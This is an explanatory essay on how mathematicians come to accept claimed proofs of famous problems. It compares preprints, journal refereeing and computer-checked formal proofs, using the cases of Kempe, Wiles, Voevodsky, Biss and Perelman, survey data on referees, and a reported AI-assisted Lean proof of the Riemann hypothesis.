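# Peer review, preprints and the acceptance of claimed solutions to famous mathematical problems

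## What it takes for a proof to be accepted

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that many people believe but nobody has yet proved. When someone claims to have proved a famous one, other mathematicians have to decide whether to accept the proof. Journals have asked experts to help with that decision since the nineteenth century. Since the 1990s specialists have also been able to read claimed proofs online before journals publish them, and since the 2010s software has checked a growing number of proofs step by step. These checks can give different results. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional spaces, on a public server in 2002 and 2003, and specialists accepted it although he never submitted it to a journal. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a,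 b and c with a + b = c, appeared in a refereed journal in 2021, but most specialists do not accept it.

### What a proof is, and what a gap is

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) traces logicians' exact definition of a proof to David Hilbert, about a century ago. Given a list of axioms, a proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". The last statement is the theorem. Checking such a proof takes patience but no insight, because each line either follows the rule or breaks it.

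Almost nobody writes fully formal proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) pointed out that Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to do so in *Principia Mathematica* and did not get past the elementary facts of arithmetic in three volumes. They also reported one theoretician's estimate that a formal proof of a single conjecture of Ramanujan's would take about two thousand pages, even if it assumed set theory and elementary analysis.

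A journal proof is a compressed argument for trained readers. The author cites known theorems without proving them again and skips routine steps, often with a phrase like "it is easy to see that". DeDeo and Duede (2026) measure this compression in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, using a recent theorem in combinatorics, the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Its published proof has about 13,000 words and seventeen labelled results. In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the same theorem takes at least 910 separately stated definitions and lemmas. When a computer fully unfolds code of this kind, the result can have hundreds of thousands of logical steps.

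Proofs normally leave out what a competent reader can supply. When mathematicians object to a gap in a proof, they usually mean a step that does not follow as written. DeDeo and Duede give the example of a botched version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. It supposes that N is the largest prime and defines M as the product of all the numbers up to N, plus one. No number from 2 to N divides M, "therefore M is prime", and M is larger than N, which is a contradiction. The gap is at "therefore", because M need not be prime. If N is 5, M is 121, which is not divisible by 2, 3, 4 or 5 but equals 11 × 11. This gap can be repaired in one line, because M must have a prime factor and that factor must be larger than N. Other gaps turn out to be fatal, and mathematicians use the same wording ("this step does not follow") for both kinds.

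Readers cannot always tell at once whether a gap in a proof is serious. In *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, the sociologist Greiffenhagen (2023) collected reports in which one expert noted a gap but admitted to having no idea how serious it was, and another, on a second reading, could no longer see why a step had seemed doubtful. Sometimes an author and a reader disagree about a proof and neither can persuade the other. The reader cannot follow a step but has no counterexample to it.

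### The usual path of a claim

A mathematician with a new proof usually explains the idea to colleagues at a blackboard first, and rethinks it if they are unconvinced. If the idea holds up, the mathematician writes it up and posts a preprint, a paper made public before, or without, review by a journal. Most mathematicians post their preprints on arXiv, a public server that opened in 1991. Its moderators do not check proofs, so a paper's presence there shows only that someone has made a claim.

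Specialists then read the preprint, run seminars on it and write to the author with questions. The topologist Thurston writes in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that one expert can often explain a significant new proof to another in the same subfield in minutes, and that members of the subfield can understand the fifteen- or twenty-page paper in a few hours or days. Outside the subfield, the same paper may be close to unreadable. Knudson (2015) writes in *A purported new mathematics proof is impenetrable* that an expert who receives a claimed solution of a famous problem first scans it for a significant new idea, and rarely gives a paper without one much more scrutiny.

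Meanwhile the author submits the paper to a journal, whose editors choose experts to referee it. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people, nearly all of them journal editors, and found that the most prestigious journals first ask several senior people for quick opinions on whether the result matters, and only then have the proof checked. Most papers get a single technical referee; editors ask for two or more only at top journals or for especially noteworthy results. Mathematicians estimate that the check takes eight to ten hours on average, though for some of them fifty hours is not unusual. The author receives the referee's questions and either revises the paper, sometimes through several rounds, or withdraws it. In mathematics more than a year typically passes between the preprint and the printed article, so specialists may have made up their minds about an important claim long before the journal's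 editors decide.

After publication, other people start to use the result, and this catches errors that careful reading misses. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, describes a case from his own work. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced that, infinitely often, neighbouring primes lie closer together than any fixed fraction of the average gap between primes. Their preprint only sketched some technical lemmas, but these resembled known ones and experts believed the theorem. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan pushed the method further and seemed to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 16, which is close to the twin prime conjecture. This looked too good to be true, so they traced their steps back to one of the sketched lemmas and found a counterexample to it. Goldston and Yıldırım, working with János Pintz, later found a correct argument.

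A proof is generally accepted when specialists treat the result as proved and build on it. No vote or official announcement marks this point. The closest thing to a written standard comes from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which in 2000 offered a million dollars for each of seven famous problems. Its rules, as Greiffenhagen quotes them, require publication in a refereed journal, a wait of at least two years, and "general acceptance in the global mathematics community". The separate requirement for acceptance shows that the institute did not expect publication to guarantee it.

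### Four questions about a claimed proof

Reports that mathematicians have "confirmed" a proof tend to conflate whether the argument is correct, whether specialists accept it, whether people understand it, and who gets the credit. A preprint, a referee's report and a computer check bear on these questions in very different ways.

| | Preprint | Referee's report | Computer check |
|---|---|---|---|
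| Is it correct? | Lets any specialist look for errors | Gives an expert opinion, usually one person's | Settles it for the exact formal statement |
| Do specialists accept it? | Gives them something to accept or reject | Counts as one specialist's view | Gives a strong reason to accept the theorem as true |
| Do people understand it? | Helps if the exposition is good | Shows that at least one reader followed it, if the referee was thorough | Does not address this |
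| Who gets the credit? | Dates the claim | Can compare it with earlier work | Does not address this |

The computer check is by far the strongest of these tools for establishing correctness, but it has two limits. First, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original conjecture. DeDeo and Duede recall an early attempt to formalize quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about primes, in which the definition of "prime" accidentally allowed no primes, so the software accepted a theorem that applied to no numbers. Second, the check covers only the formal proof. Euclid's theorem is true and has a valid Lean proof, but that proof does not fix the botched version above. So if an author releases a prose paper together with a formal proof, a reader who wants to rely on the prose still has to find out whether the two follow the same steps.

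Mathematicians were publicly debating the difference between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why long before the current wave of AI results. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computation to prove that four colours suffice for any map, Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubt about the theorem and arose because people wanted to know why it was true. The Riemann hypothesis, long the best-known open question about prime numbers, is a far larger example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude model in November 2026. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean that no human has read through. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its library confirmed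 the proof the day after its release. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but cannot yet explain why.

The way mathematicians get credit can work against understanding. Thurston described proving a series of theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, early in his career and then watching other people leave the field. He blamed papers that assumed too much background and a system in which mathematicians need "theorem-credits" of their own and saw few left to earn. In a 2026 lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao made a related argument that mathematicians should care less about who was first to a proof and more about digesting it through exposition, refereeing and publication.

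### Proof as a social process, and proof as a fact

Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about how much the community determines whether something is a proof. De Millo and colleagues gave the classic statement of the social view in a critique of program verification, the attempt to prove software correct by formal logic. They argued that mathematics itself does not work that way. In their account, a proof is a message that people come to believe as they retell it, simplify it, generalize it, use it and connect it to other things they know. Among their examples were two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The teams exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. A third team then obtained the American result by another route, which shifted the weight of opinion without any formal derivation, and the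 Japanese team went back to reconsider.

Granville makes a similar case in *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact*, a 2023 interview in Quanta Magazine. He argues that the point of a proof is to persuade, and that the best verification available is that many people have looked at it from different perspectives. He thinks Mochizuki broke the compact by choosing to be obscure. Within three months of Mochizuki's announcement, O'Neil (2012) had written in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that the burden of convincing others lies with the claimant, and that there is no proof until other mathematicians are convinced.

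The opposing view holds that numbers exist and that facts about them do not depend on what anyone thinks. In the example from Scientific American's *Proofs and Guarantees*, 3 is less than 5 because of how the two numbers are related. On this view, an argument for such a fact is sound or unsound from the day its author writes it, and the community only finds out which. Many who hold this view add that an ordinary proof is correct when a corresponding full formal derivation exists, even if nobody ever writes the derivation down.

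In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a claimed proof of the four-colour conjecture, which was accepted until Percy Heawood found a flaw eleven years later. If acceptance made an argument a proof, Kempe would have had a proof until 1890 and then lost it, but mathematicians say he never had one. Their way of speaking fits the objective view, that a proof is valid or invalid whether or not anyone accepts it. But that view gave nobody a way to know during those eleven years that Kempe's argument was flawed, and the error came to light because another mathematician read the paper.

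The two sides disagree less about truth than about what entitles anyone to believe a theorem. De Millo and colleagues accept that when mathematicians finally settle on a theorem, they take it to be true in the sense that a formal derivation could exist. But their 1979 essay predicted that people would have to believe formal verifications blindly or not at all, because the verifications are unreadable and so nobody can discuss or reuse them. *Letter to the Editor*, a reply in the same journal, disputed the essay's conclusions about verification at the time. The Riemann case now counts heavily against the prediction, because within a day specialists had good grounds for confidence that did not depend on anyone having read the argument.

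Defenders of the social view have since shifted their emphasis from belief to understanding. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* argues that a proof must be shareable and intelligible and must give people insight, which the Riemann code so far does not. This argument is about what should count as a proof, not whether the hypothesis is true.

When a claimed proof exists only in prose, the community's judgement is still the main guide to whether it is correct. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022), which takes Mochizuki as its main case, explains that appealing to formal derivation seldom settles disputes over such proofs, because turning an argument into a derivation requires an exact understanding of every detail, and the two sides disagree about whether the details hold together.

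## Journal refereeing and what it catches

When a journal's editors send a claimed proof to a referee, they get at least one reader who has agreed to look for mistakes. *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) dates the general emphasis on outside reviewers to the twentieth century. It cites a study of referees' reports on mathematical papers for the Royal Society of London between 1832 and 1900, which found that a weak paper sometimes got through because of its author's standing. Errors by Alfred Kempe, Andrew Wiles and Vladimir Voevodsky show what expert readers notice and what they miss.

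### Kempe's proof, 1879 to 1890

*Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) traces the four-colour conjecture to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties of England and noticed that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. Kempe, a barrister who had studied under the mathematician Arthur Cayley, published his proof in 1879 in the newly founded American Journal of Mathematics. Cayley's friend J. J. Sylvester had commissioned the paper.

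Kempe supposed that some maps need more than four colours and considered one with the fewest countries. Cayley had shown that it is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every meeting point. If such a map has C countries, P meeting points and B borders, then 3P = 2B, because three borders leave each point and each border has two ends. By Euler's formula, C + P = B + 2. Together these equations give 2B = 6C − 12, so the average country has 6 − 12/C borders, and some country must have five or fewer.

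Kempe took that country out, coloured the smaller map with four colours and tried to put the country back. If it has two or three neighbours, a colour is left over for it. Suppose it has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order. Kempe looked at the chain of red and green countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain does not reach the green neighbour, he could swap red and green along it, which turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the country in the middle. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so he could swap blue and yellow along the chain that starts at the blue neighbour and free blue instead.

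Kempe's proof fails in the case of five neighbours where one colour appears twice, for example red, blue, green, yellow and blue in order. In the hard case, a red–green chain joins the red and green neighbours and cuts off one blue neighbour, while a red–yellow chain joins the red and yellow neighbours and cuts off the other. Kempe used two swaps to turn one blue neighbour yellow and the other green, which frees blue. Each swap is valid by itself. But the two chains can cross, as the course notes *The Four-Colour Theorem* explain. The swap that turns one blue neighbour yellow can then also recolour countries in the red–yellow chain. That breaks the barrier the other swap relies on, and two countries with a common border can end up with the same colour.

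Heawood exposed the flaw with an example on which Kempe's procedure fails. Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, calls the flaw a subtlety that the rest of the mathematics community had missed. A reader who checks Kempe's two swaps separately finds nothing wrong, because the error appears only when both are made on the same map.

### Wiles's proof, 1993 to 1995

Referees caught a serious fault in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before it was published. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles announced the proof on 23 June 1993, at the end of three lectures in Cambridge. Rubin and Silverberg's *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures* describes the lectures.

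The proof works by contradiction. A solution with a prime exponent p would give the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x − cᵖ). This is an elliptic curve, meaning that its equation sets y² equal to a cubic expression in x. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that this curve could not be modular, which means that it could not correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function of complex numbers. Wiles set out to show that every elliptic curve in a large class, which would include this one, is modular. If that is true, neither the curve nor the solution can exist.

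Faltings (1995) explains where the 1993 argument fell short in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*. Every elliptic curve has an associated representation, which describes how the symmetries of the algebraic numbers move certain points on the curve. One algebraic system, R, describes all the representations with suitable properties, and another, T, describes those that come from modular forms. If R and T are the same, the curve is modular.

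Wiles had a numerical test for whether R and T are the same. R gives rise to a finite group, T gives rise to a power of 3 that Faltings calls η, and the group always has at least η elements. If it has exactly η elements, R and T are the same, so Wiles had to prove that it has no more than η. He tried to do this with an Euler system, a tool due to Kolyvagin that works level by level. With the level he had, which rests on a theorem of Flach, he could prove only that adding any element of the group to itself η times gives zero. This does not limit the size of the group. If η is 9, for example, a group with 81 elements can meet the condition. Wiles needed higher levels of the Euler system, and he could not construct them.

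Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015) describes how the error in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to light. The editor of Inventiones Mathematicae divided the 200-page manuscript among six referees. Nick Katz, a Princeton colleague of Wiles, spent two months checking every logical step of his part with the French mathematician Luc Illusie. Whenever they could not follow something, Katz emailed Wiles, who supplied a fix. In late August one of the answers did not satisfy them, and when Wiles looked at the step again he saw that it failed. Katz had earlier heard Wiles give a whole lecture course on the proof without noticing the problem, according to Greiffenhagen, and found it only when he had to be able to follow every step.

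Wiles did not release the manuscript while he tried to repair it. In December 1993 only the referees and a few confidants knew of the gap, but other mathematicians had heard rumours and were asking for a draft so that they could try to fix it. Wiles brought in Richard Taylor, a former student. Small corrections did not work. In September 1994, close to giving up, Wiles realised that an approach he had abandoned three years earlier would work.

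Faltings says that the new argument goes around the gap, which is more exact than Nautilus's description of the gap as mended. Taylor and Wiles chose sets of extra primes, each leaving remainder 1 when divided by a high power of 3, and used them to enlarge R and T. As the power of 3 grows, the enlarged systems become so simple that they must be equal, and undoing the enlargement shows that R and T are equal too. This settles a basic case, and a separate comparison of sizes extends the result to the remaining cases. The proof appeared in the Annals of Mathematics in May 1995. *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (Wiles, 1995) gives the main argument in 109 pages and relies on a 20-page companion paper by Taylor and Wiles for the critical step.

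The episode is often cited as a success for refereeing, and it was, but it was far from typical because a single referee usually spends little time on a paper. Even a large effort can leave referees less than certain, as happened with Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres.

### Voevodsky's errors, found years later

Voevodsky, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, gave a lecture there, *Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky, 2014), in which he described two serious errors in his own work. The first was in a paper he wrote in 1992–93, which became part of the basis for motivic cohomology, a theory that adapts tools for studying shapes to the solutions of polynomial equations. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research. Voevodsky discovered the error only in 1999–2000, when he lectured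 on the paper while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The proof of a key lemma was wrong, and the lemma as stated could not be saved. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

The other error lasted longer. Around 1990 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem that linked ∞-groupoids, a kind of algebraic structure, with homotopy types, which capture the features of a shape that survive continuous deformation. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a preprint whose argument implied that the theorem was false. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply, and Voevodsky still believed this until the autumn of 2013. The list of his papers on the institute's website, *Publications*, now carries a warning that Simpson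 showed the main theorem to be false.

Voevodsky gave several reasons why the errors survived. Readers seldom check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to verify and looks like arguments they know to be correct. Simpson had a counterexample but could not say which step of the original paper was wrong, so nobody could be sure which side had made the mistake. Because Kapranov and Voevodsky had strong reputations, other researchers stopped using the theorem without challenging it.

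For fifteen years the published literature contained a false theorem that specialists were avoiding, and an outsider who had only the paper to go by would not have known. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had a similar experience as an editor. Nobody would answer requests for an opinion on a certain paper, and the editor learned only from a conversation at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not yet found a mistake in it.

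### Why some flawed proofs can be repaired

Wiles's proof and Voevodsky's motivic paper were repaired, but the theorem of Kapranov and Voevodsky was not. Granville explains such differences by how robust the plan of a proof is. A plan is robust if each of its main steps is plausible on grounds other than the written argument, so that when one route to a step fails there is probably another. Granville was in the audience when Wiles sketched his proof in Cambridge in 1993. The specialists there already knew how Fermat's theorem would follow from the result Wiles was claiming, and every step he sketched was either within reach of current methods or came with a reasonable plan. They expected some details to change. When one step failed, Wiles could keep the overall plan and look for another way to reach the same intermediate result.

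In 1996 Voevodsky proposed a plan for proving the Bloch–Kato conjecture, a major problem in algebra. Other mathematicians proved some parts of the plan and replaced others, and the proof was complete in 2011.

A correct proof may be much longer than the flawed one it replaces. In his lecture, Voevodsky recalled that Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of the first lemma in a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch. The replacement proof took thirty pages where Bloch had used a paragraph, and it did not become public until 1993. Until then, almost all the claims in the paper had no proof.

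Granville's main example of a failure is Daniel Biss, who published papers in homotopy theory, the study of shapes up to continuous deformation, in several leading journals in the early 2000s. One of them, in the Annals, had a mistake in Proposition 4.5 that invalidated the main result. Nikolai Mnev, a mathematician in St Petersburg, found the mistake and quietly told Biss and other experts, expecting a correction or a retraction. After four years he posted his objections publicly because he worried that others would build on the work. In 2017 another journal retracted a 2002 paper by Biss on the grounds that its definitions were ambiguous and most of its results false. Granville observes that in the more abstract parts of mathematics such errors are often in the definitions or the simplest arguments, which get the least scrutiny. A better proof of a later step can't fix a wrong definition,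 because everything that follows is about the wrong object.

Kempe's proof falls somewhere between. Heawood salvaged enough of it to prove that five colours always suffice, and later mathematicians built on Kempe's list of unavoidable cases. According to Wilson, they replaced the troublesome five-sided country with larger groups of countries, and looked for a list such that every map contains at least one entry and no entry can occur in a smallest counterexample. Appel and Haken completed such a list in 1976, with the help of a computer. But the gap Heawood found in 1890 was more than a technicality, since closing it took another 86 years.

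Robustness explains outcomes well once they are known, but it is less reliable as a guide beforehand, because Biss's results had also seemed plausible to experts. Granville accepts that there may be no right answer about when to give up on a brilliant plan with a gap in it.

### What referees do with a paper

Greiffenhagen's study gives the most detailed picture of how referees work. It draws on 95 interviews, 120 short opinions on the importance of papers, 100 technical reports and 50 emails. Earlier studies were much smaller: one surveyed 13 editors, and another interviewed seven mathematicians. The sample leans towards strong journals, since 70 of the 111 journals the editors discussed rank in the top quarter of the field, and the interviewees decided which documents to share. The study is therefore good evidence of how conscientious people at good journals describe their work, but it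 cannot show how often referees catch or miss errors.

Nobody knows how often refereed mathematics papers are wrong. A past editor of Mathematical Reviews, which publishes summaries of new papers, once suggested half in jest that 50 per cent of published mathematics papers are flawed. In 1935 Lecat listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Neither figure is an estimate of the error rate in refereed papers.

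Referees rarely read a proof line by line. They usually find the overall structure, pass over the steps that look routine and spend time on the ones they would not know how to do. One interviewee said that on a well-known question an expert may open a 70-page paper at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be". Another admitted to reading the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and simply believing the second part because it was plausible. Referees also slow down when a theorem looks too strong for the methods behind it, or when the writing suddenly becomes less careful.

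Selective checking is a sensible way to use a few hours. It is good at catching a weak central idea behind an ambitious claim, but poor at catching the kind of error Voevodsky warned about, which sits in a passage that looks familiar. In the survey of 13 editors, only about half expected referees to check every detail.

When referees find a problem, it is seldom an outright mistake. More often a step is unclear and they ask for more detail. Authors can usually supply it, but a change in one place may cause trouble in another, and a referee may lose patience after two or three rounds. One editor's rule was to reject a paper if the referee still could not tell whether the proof was right after three attempts.

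Referees in mathematics normally know who wrote a paper, and several interviewees said that they check papers by established authors less closely than papers by recent PhDs. They defended this as a way to save time, and said they trust an author only in areas where the author has a record. Editors recognised the danger of this trust. One said the hardest cases are papers by very good mathematicians on very technical matters, where everyone believes the conclusions but the proof is subtly wrong.

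Standards vary between journals too. Some editors thought that refereeing at lower-ranking journals hardly exists, although one pointed out that those journals ask referees who get fewer requests and so have more time. Referees' reports sometimes cover only the first half of a paper. An editor who has already kept the author waiting for many months may accept such a report, and one said that in this position, "I grudgingly publish the paper as is."

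Leading journals collect quick opinions on a paper before the technical check, and one editor in the companion article expected senior mathematicians to spend one to five minutes on this. The detailed check often goes to a younger mathematician, who has more time. At some journals a paper that passes the first stage has an 80 to 90 per cent chance of acceptance, while at others the chance is still below half. One editor said that most rejected papers fail because they are not interesting enough, not because of mistakes, so a rejection from a leading journal is very weak evidence about whether the proof is right.

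Authors often find their own errors after a referee has passed the paper. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees discovered a fatal mistake while correcting the page proofs of an article for Inventiones and had to withdraw it. Somebody else proved the same result two years later.

### How far mathematicians trust publication

Surveys of working mathematicians are a better source than editors on how much weight refereeing carries. In an online survey of 118 American mathematicians, reported by Mejía-Ramos and Weber in 2014, 72 per cent agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to believe a proof because an academic journal had published it. This is weaker than it sounds, since someone who does so only occasionally can still agree. Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians' criteria for accepting theorems and proofs*, also point out that only 28 per cent of the respondents were faculty members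 and that more than half had never refereed a paper.

Aiso Heinze ran an exploratory online survey of 40 German mathematicians, published in 2010. On average, they said they frequently accept a theorem in their daily work if its proof appeared long ago and nothing has contradicted it since. Full professors relied less on journals and the community than doctoral students and postdocs did. These results are only suggestive because the sample was small.

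Dreher and Heinze surveyed 243 mathematicians who had attended workshops at the research institute in Oberwolfach, Germany. At least 114 were full professors, and 191 had refereed three or more papers. The questionnaire asked when they accept a theorem as valid in their own work and scored their answers on a six-point scale. They agreed most strongly with checking the proof themselves step by step. They gave moderate support to three other grounds. The strongest of these was knowing that enough other mathematicians had checked the proof, followed by checking part of it themselves, and then by its publication in a refereed journal.

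Full professors trusted journals less than postdocs did, by 0.73 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference. People who had never refereed trusted journals more than experienced referees did, by about one standard deviation. This second gap fits the idea that refereeing teaches people how little a referee may check, but only seven respondents said they had never refereed.

The answers fell into three groups. A minority accepted only proofs they had checked step by step themselves. The other two groups were about equal in size. One relied more on its own partial checks than on journals, and the other relied more on journals. Dreher and Heinze warn that the answers are self-reported and that respondents may have chosen the one that sounds most respectable. Mathematicians would like to be seen checking every step themselves, but no one could do so for every theorem they use. The surveys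 also concern theorems that people use from day to day. Trust in publication alone is probably lower for a claimed solution of a famous problem, because specialists know that most such attempts fail.

### Whether mathematics needs formal refereeing

In his 2017 *Times Literary Supplement* essay *The end of an error?*, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, asks what journals add. He distinguishes formal peer review, which a journal organises, from informal peer review, which happens whenever an academic reads a paper and forms a judgement of it. He considers informal review essential but doubts that mathematics needs formal review.

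Gowers contrasts a failure of refereeing with two cases in which experts correctly judged unrefereed work. In 1998 the Lancet, a leading medical journal, published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and it did not retract the paper until 2010. Perelman never submitted his preprints to a journal, but experts established that they were right. In 2017 Norbert Blum, a respected computer scientist, posted a claimed solution of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In a careful paper, he explained how his argument avoided the known pitfalls. Within days readers noticed that one of its key statements contradicted a known result. They then found exactly where the argument went wrong, and a week or two later Blum withdrew the claim.

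Gowers then examines what formal refereeing is supposed to provide. On reliability, he argues that his confidence in a theorem comes from knowing that experts have accepted it, some of them after reading it carefully, and that without this he would be uneasy about using even a published result. Dreher and Heinze's respondents ranked their reasons the same way. On selection, he found that a website which sorted each day's preprints by his interests worked better than following journals, and he dislikes that committees judge people by the names of the journals they publish in. He sees more value in refereeing as a source of feedback, because referees do improve papers and the system guarantees every paper at least one reader. Preprint servers with public comment pages could in theory replace this, but most papers on such sites get no comments, because nobody feels obliged to write any. He therefore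 favours gradual change over abolition.

Gowers's case is strongest for famous problems, which attract expert readers whether or not an editor asks for them. But informal review can fail even when there are plenty of readers. Kempe's proof was in print for eleven years before anyone refuted it. Several seminars studied Voevodsky's motivic paper and built on it for about six years, which is the sort of acceptance that Gowers trusts. The error surfaced because Deligne checked every step, which is closer to what Katz did for Inventiones than to what most readers of a preprint do. Seminar readers want to use a result and can skip a step they do not follow, whereas a good referee is supposed to stop and ask about it.

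Most of Greiffenhagen's editors wanted to keep refereeing, though few made large claims for it. One said that it "adds a bit of certainty". They thought that it often improves a paper's presentation considerably, and almost all of them trusted a published paper more than one that was only on arXiv. Some journals therefore will not accept a paper that depends on a result no journal has yet accepted. Several interviewees reported that some colleagues make a blunter version of Gowers's argument, that if a result matters, people will read it on arXiv and find the errors, and if nobody reads it, it makes no difference whether it is correct. But a paper can go unread for years and then become important, and by then whoever needs it may have no expert reader to rely on. Greiffenhagen heard of a doctoral student who was about to finish when an error turned up in a published paper on which the thesis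 depended. Refereeing had not caught the error, but such cases would presumably be more common without it.

A guaranteed reader matters most to authors without a reputation. Granville, who has edited several journals, says that many referees are especially generous to unknown authors and show them how to correct an argument or strengthen a theorem. He opposes hiding authors' names from referees because he finds that referees are curter with someone they cannot identify. The American Mathematical Society, however, introduced anonymous submission at two of its journals in 2022 to reduce bias. The guarantee is also limited, because some editors reject 70 or 80 per cent of submissions themselves, and at a top journal a paper that gets past them may receive only a few minutes of a senior expert's attention.

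Journal refereeing can work for an outsider with a real result. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a 57-year-old mathematician almost unknown in the field, claimed a breakthrough on the gaps between prime numbers. Granville recalls that experts were at first reluctant to take on such a difficult manuscript from an unknown author, but that once they started reading, they quickly saw it was special.

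## Proofs judged from preprints, 2002 to 2013

Zhang sent his paper to a journal, and most specialists heard of it only after the referees had approved it. Perelman posted three papers on arXiv between November 2002 and July 2003 without submitting them to a journal. He left other mathematicians to decide whether they were right, which took about three and a half years.

### Perelman's argument

The Poincaré conjecture is about three-dimensional spaces that are finite in size and have no boundary. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether such a space must be a three-dimensional sphere, up to stretching and bending, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. In the two-dimensional version, the surface of a ball meets this condition, but the surface of a doughnut doesn't, because a loop can get stuck around the hole. Poincaré and several leading topologists tried to prove the conjecture, but every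 attempt had a flaw (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2010). Thurston later proposed a broader statement, the geometrization conjecture, which says that every such space splits into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries. The Poincaré conjecture follows from it.

Perelman completed a programme that Richard Hamilton had started in 1982. Hamilton's idea was to let the space change shape according to an equation called the Ricci flow:

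∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)

Here g is the metric, which defines distances in the space, t is time, and Ric(g) is a measure of curvature. Positively curved regions shrink and negatively curved regions expand, so the flow tends to even out curvature much as heat conduction evens out temperature. A round three-dimensional sphere of initial radius r stays round as it shrinks. Its squared radius at time t is r² − 4t, so it vanishes at time r²/4. Hamilton proved that a space that passes Poincaré's test and starts with positive Ricci curvature everywhere also becomes round as it shrinks to a point, so it must be a sphere.

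Other spaces can develop a singularity, a place where the curvature becomes infinite, before the rest of the space has shrunk. Typically a thin neck between two larger regions pinches off. Hamilton's remedy was to cut the neck, glue a cap onto each end and restart the flow, a procedure called surgery. But nobody could rule out a kind of singularity that surgery cannot remove, or the possibility that the surgeries would come closer and closer together in time and the flow would never get past a certain moment.

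Kleiner and Lott's *Notes on Perelman's papers* breaks Perelman's solution into steps. Near any singularity of the Ricci flow, the space has one of a short list of known shapes, and these parts can be cut out by a well-defined surgery. Only finitely many surgeries happen in any finite time. If every loop in the original space can shrink to a point, the whole space disappears in finite time under the flow with surgery. Tracing the surgeries backwards then shows that the original space consists of pieces from a known list joined together. The condition on loops excludes every piece except spheres, and spheres joined together make another sphere, so the original space is a sphere.

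Perelman's main new tool was a quantity he called entropy, which never decreases under the flow. He used it to prove that a region of moderate curvature cannot lose almost all of its volume as a singularity approaches. This ruled out the singularity that had worried Hamilton. It also let mathematicians repeatedly magnify the space around a singularity and get a sensible limiting shape to study.

### How specialists checked it

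Perelman's three preprints total about 70 pages. In the first, *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications*, dated 11 November 2002, he promised only to "carry out some details of Hamilton program". He left the harder arguments about surgery for a later paper and ended with a brief sketch of how geometrization would follow. He gave those arguments in *Ricci flow with surgery on three-manifolds*, posted in March 2003. The third preprint, posted that July, shows that the flow ends in finite time, which gives a shortcut to the Poincaré conjecture.

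Perelman lectured on the work at MIT, Stony Brook, Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania. He then went home to St Petersburg and kept answering questions by e-mail. In January 2004 Discover's *Top Mathematics Stories of 2003* (2004) reported that mathematicians were still unsure whether he was right.

Bruce Kleiner and John Lott posted their notes on a public website while they were still working through the papers. They posted notes on the first preprint in June 2003, a version covering the first two in September 2004, and a fuller version on arXiv in May 2006. Geometry and Topology published the refereed article in 2008. The Clay Mathematics Institute supported a workshop on the surgery argument at Princeton in August 2004 and part of the writing. Kleiner and Lott thank 21 colleagues by name for comments and corrections, including several who were writing rival accounts. The teams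 were therefore not fully independent, but each draft had expert readers who needed the details to be right.

Kleiner and Lott found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in Perelman's papers, but no serious problems, which they defined as problems that Perelman's own methods could not correct. Mathematicians usually give a less precise test of whether a gap can be repaired.

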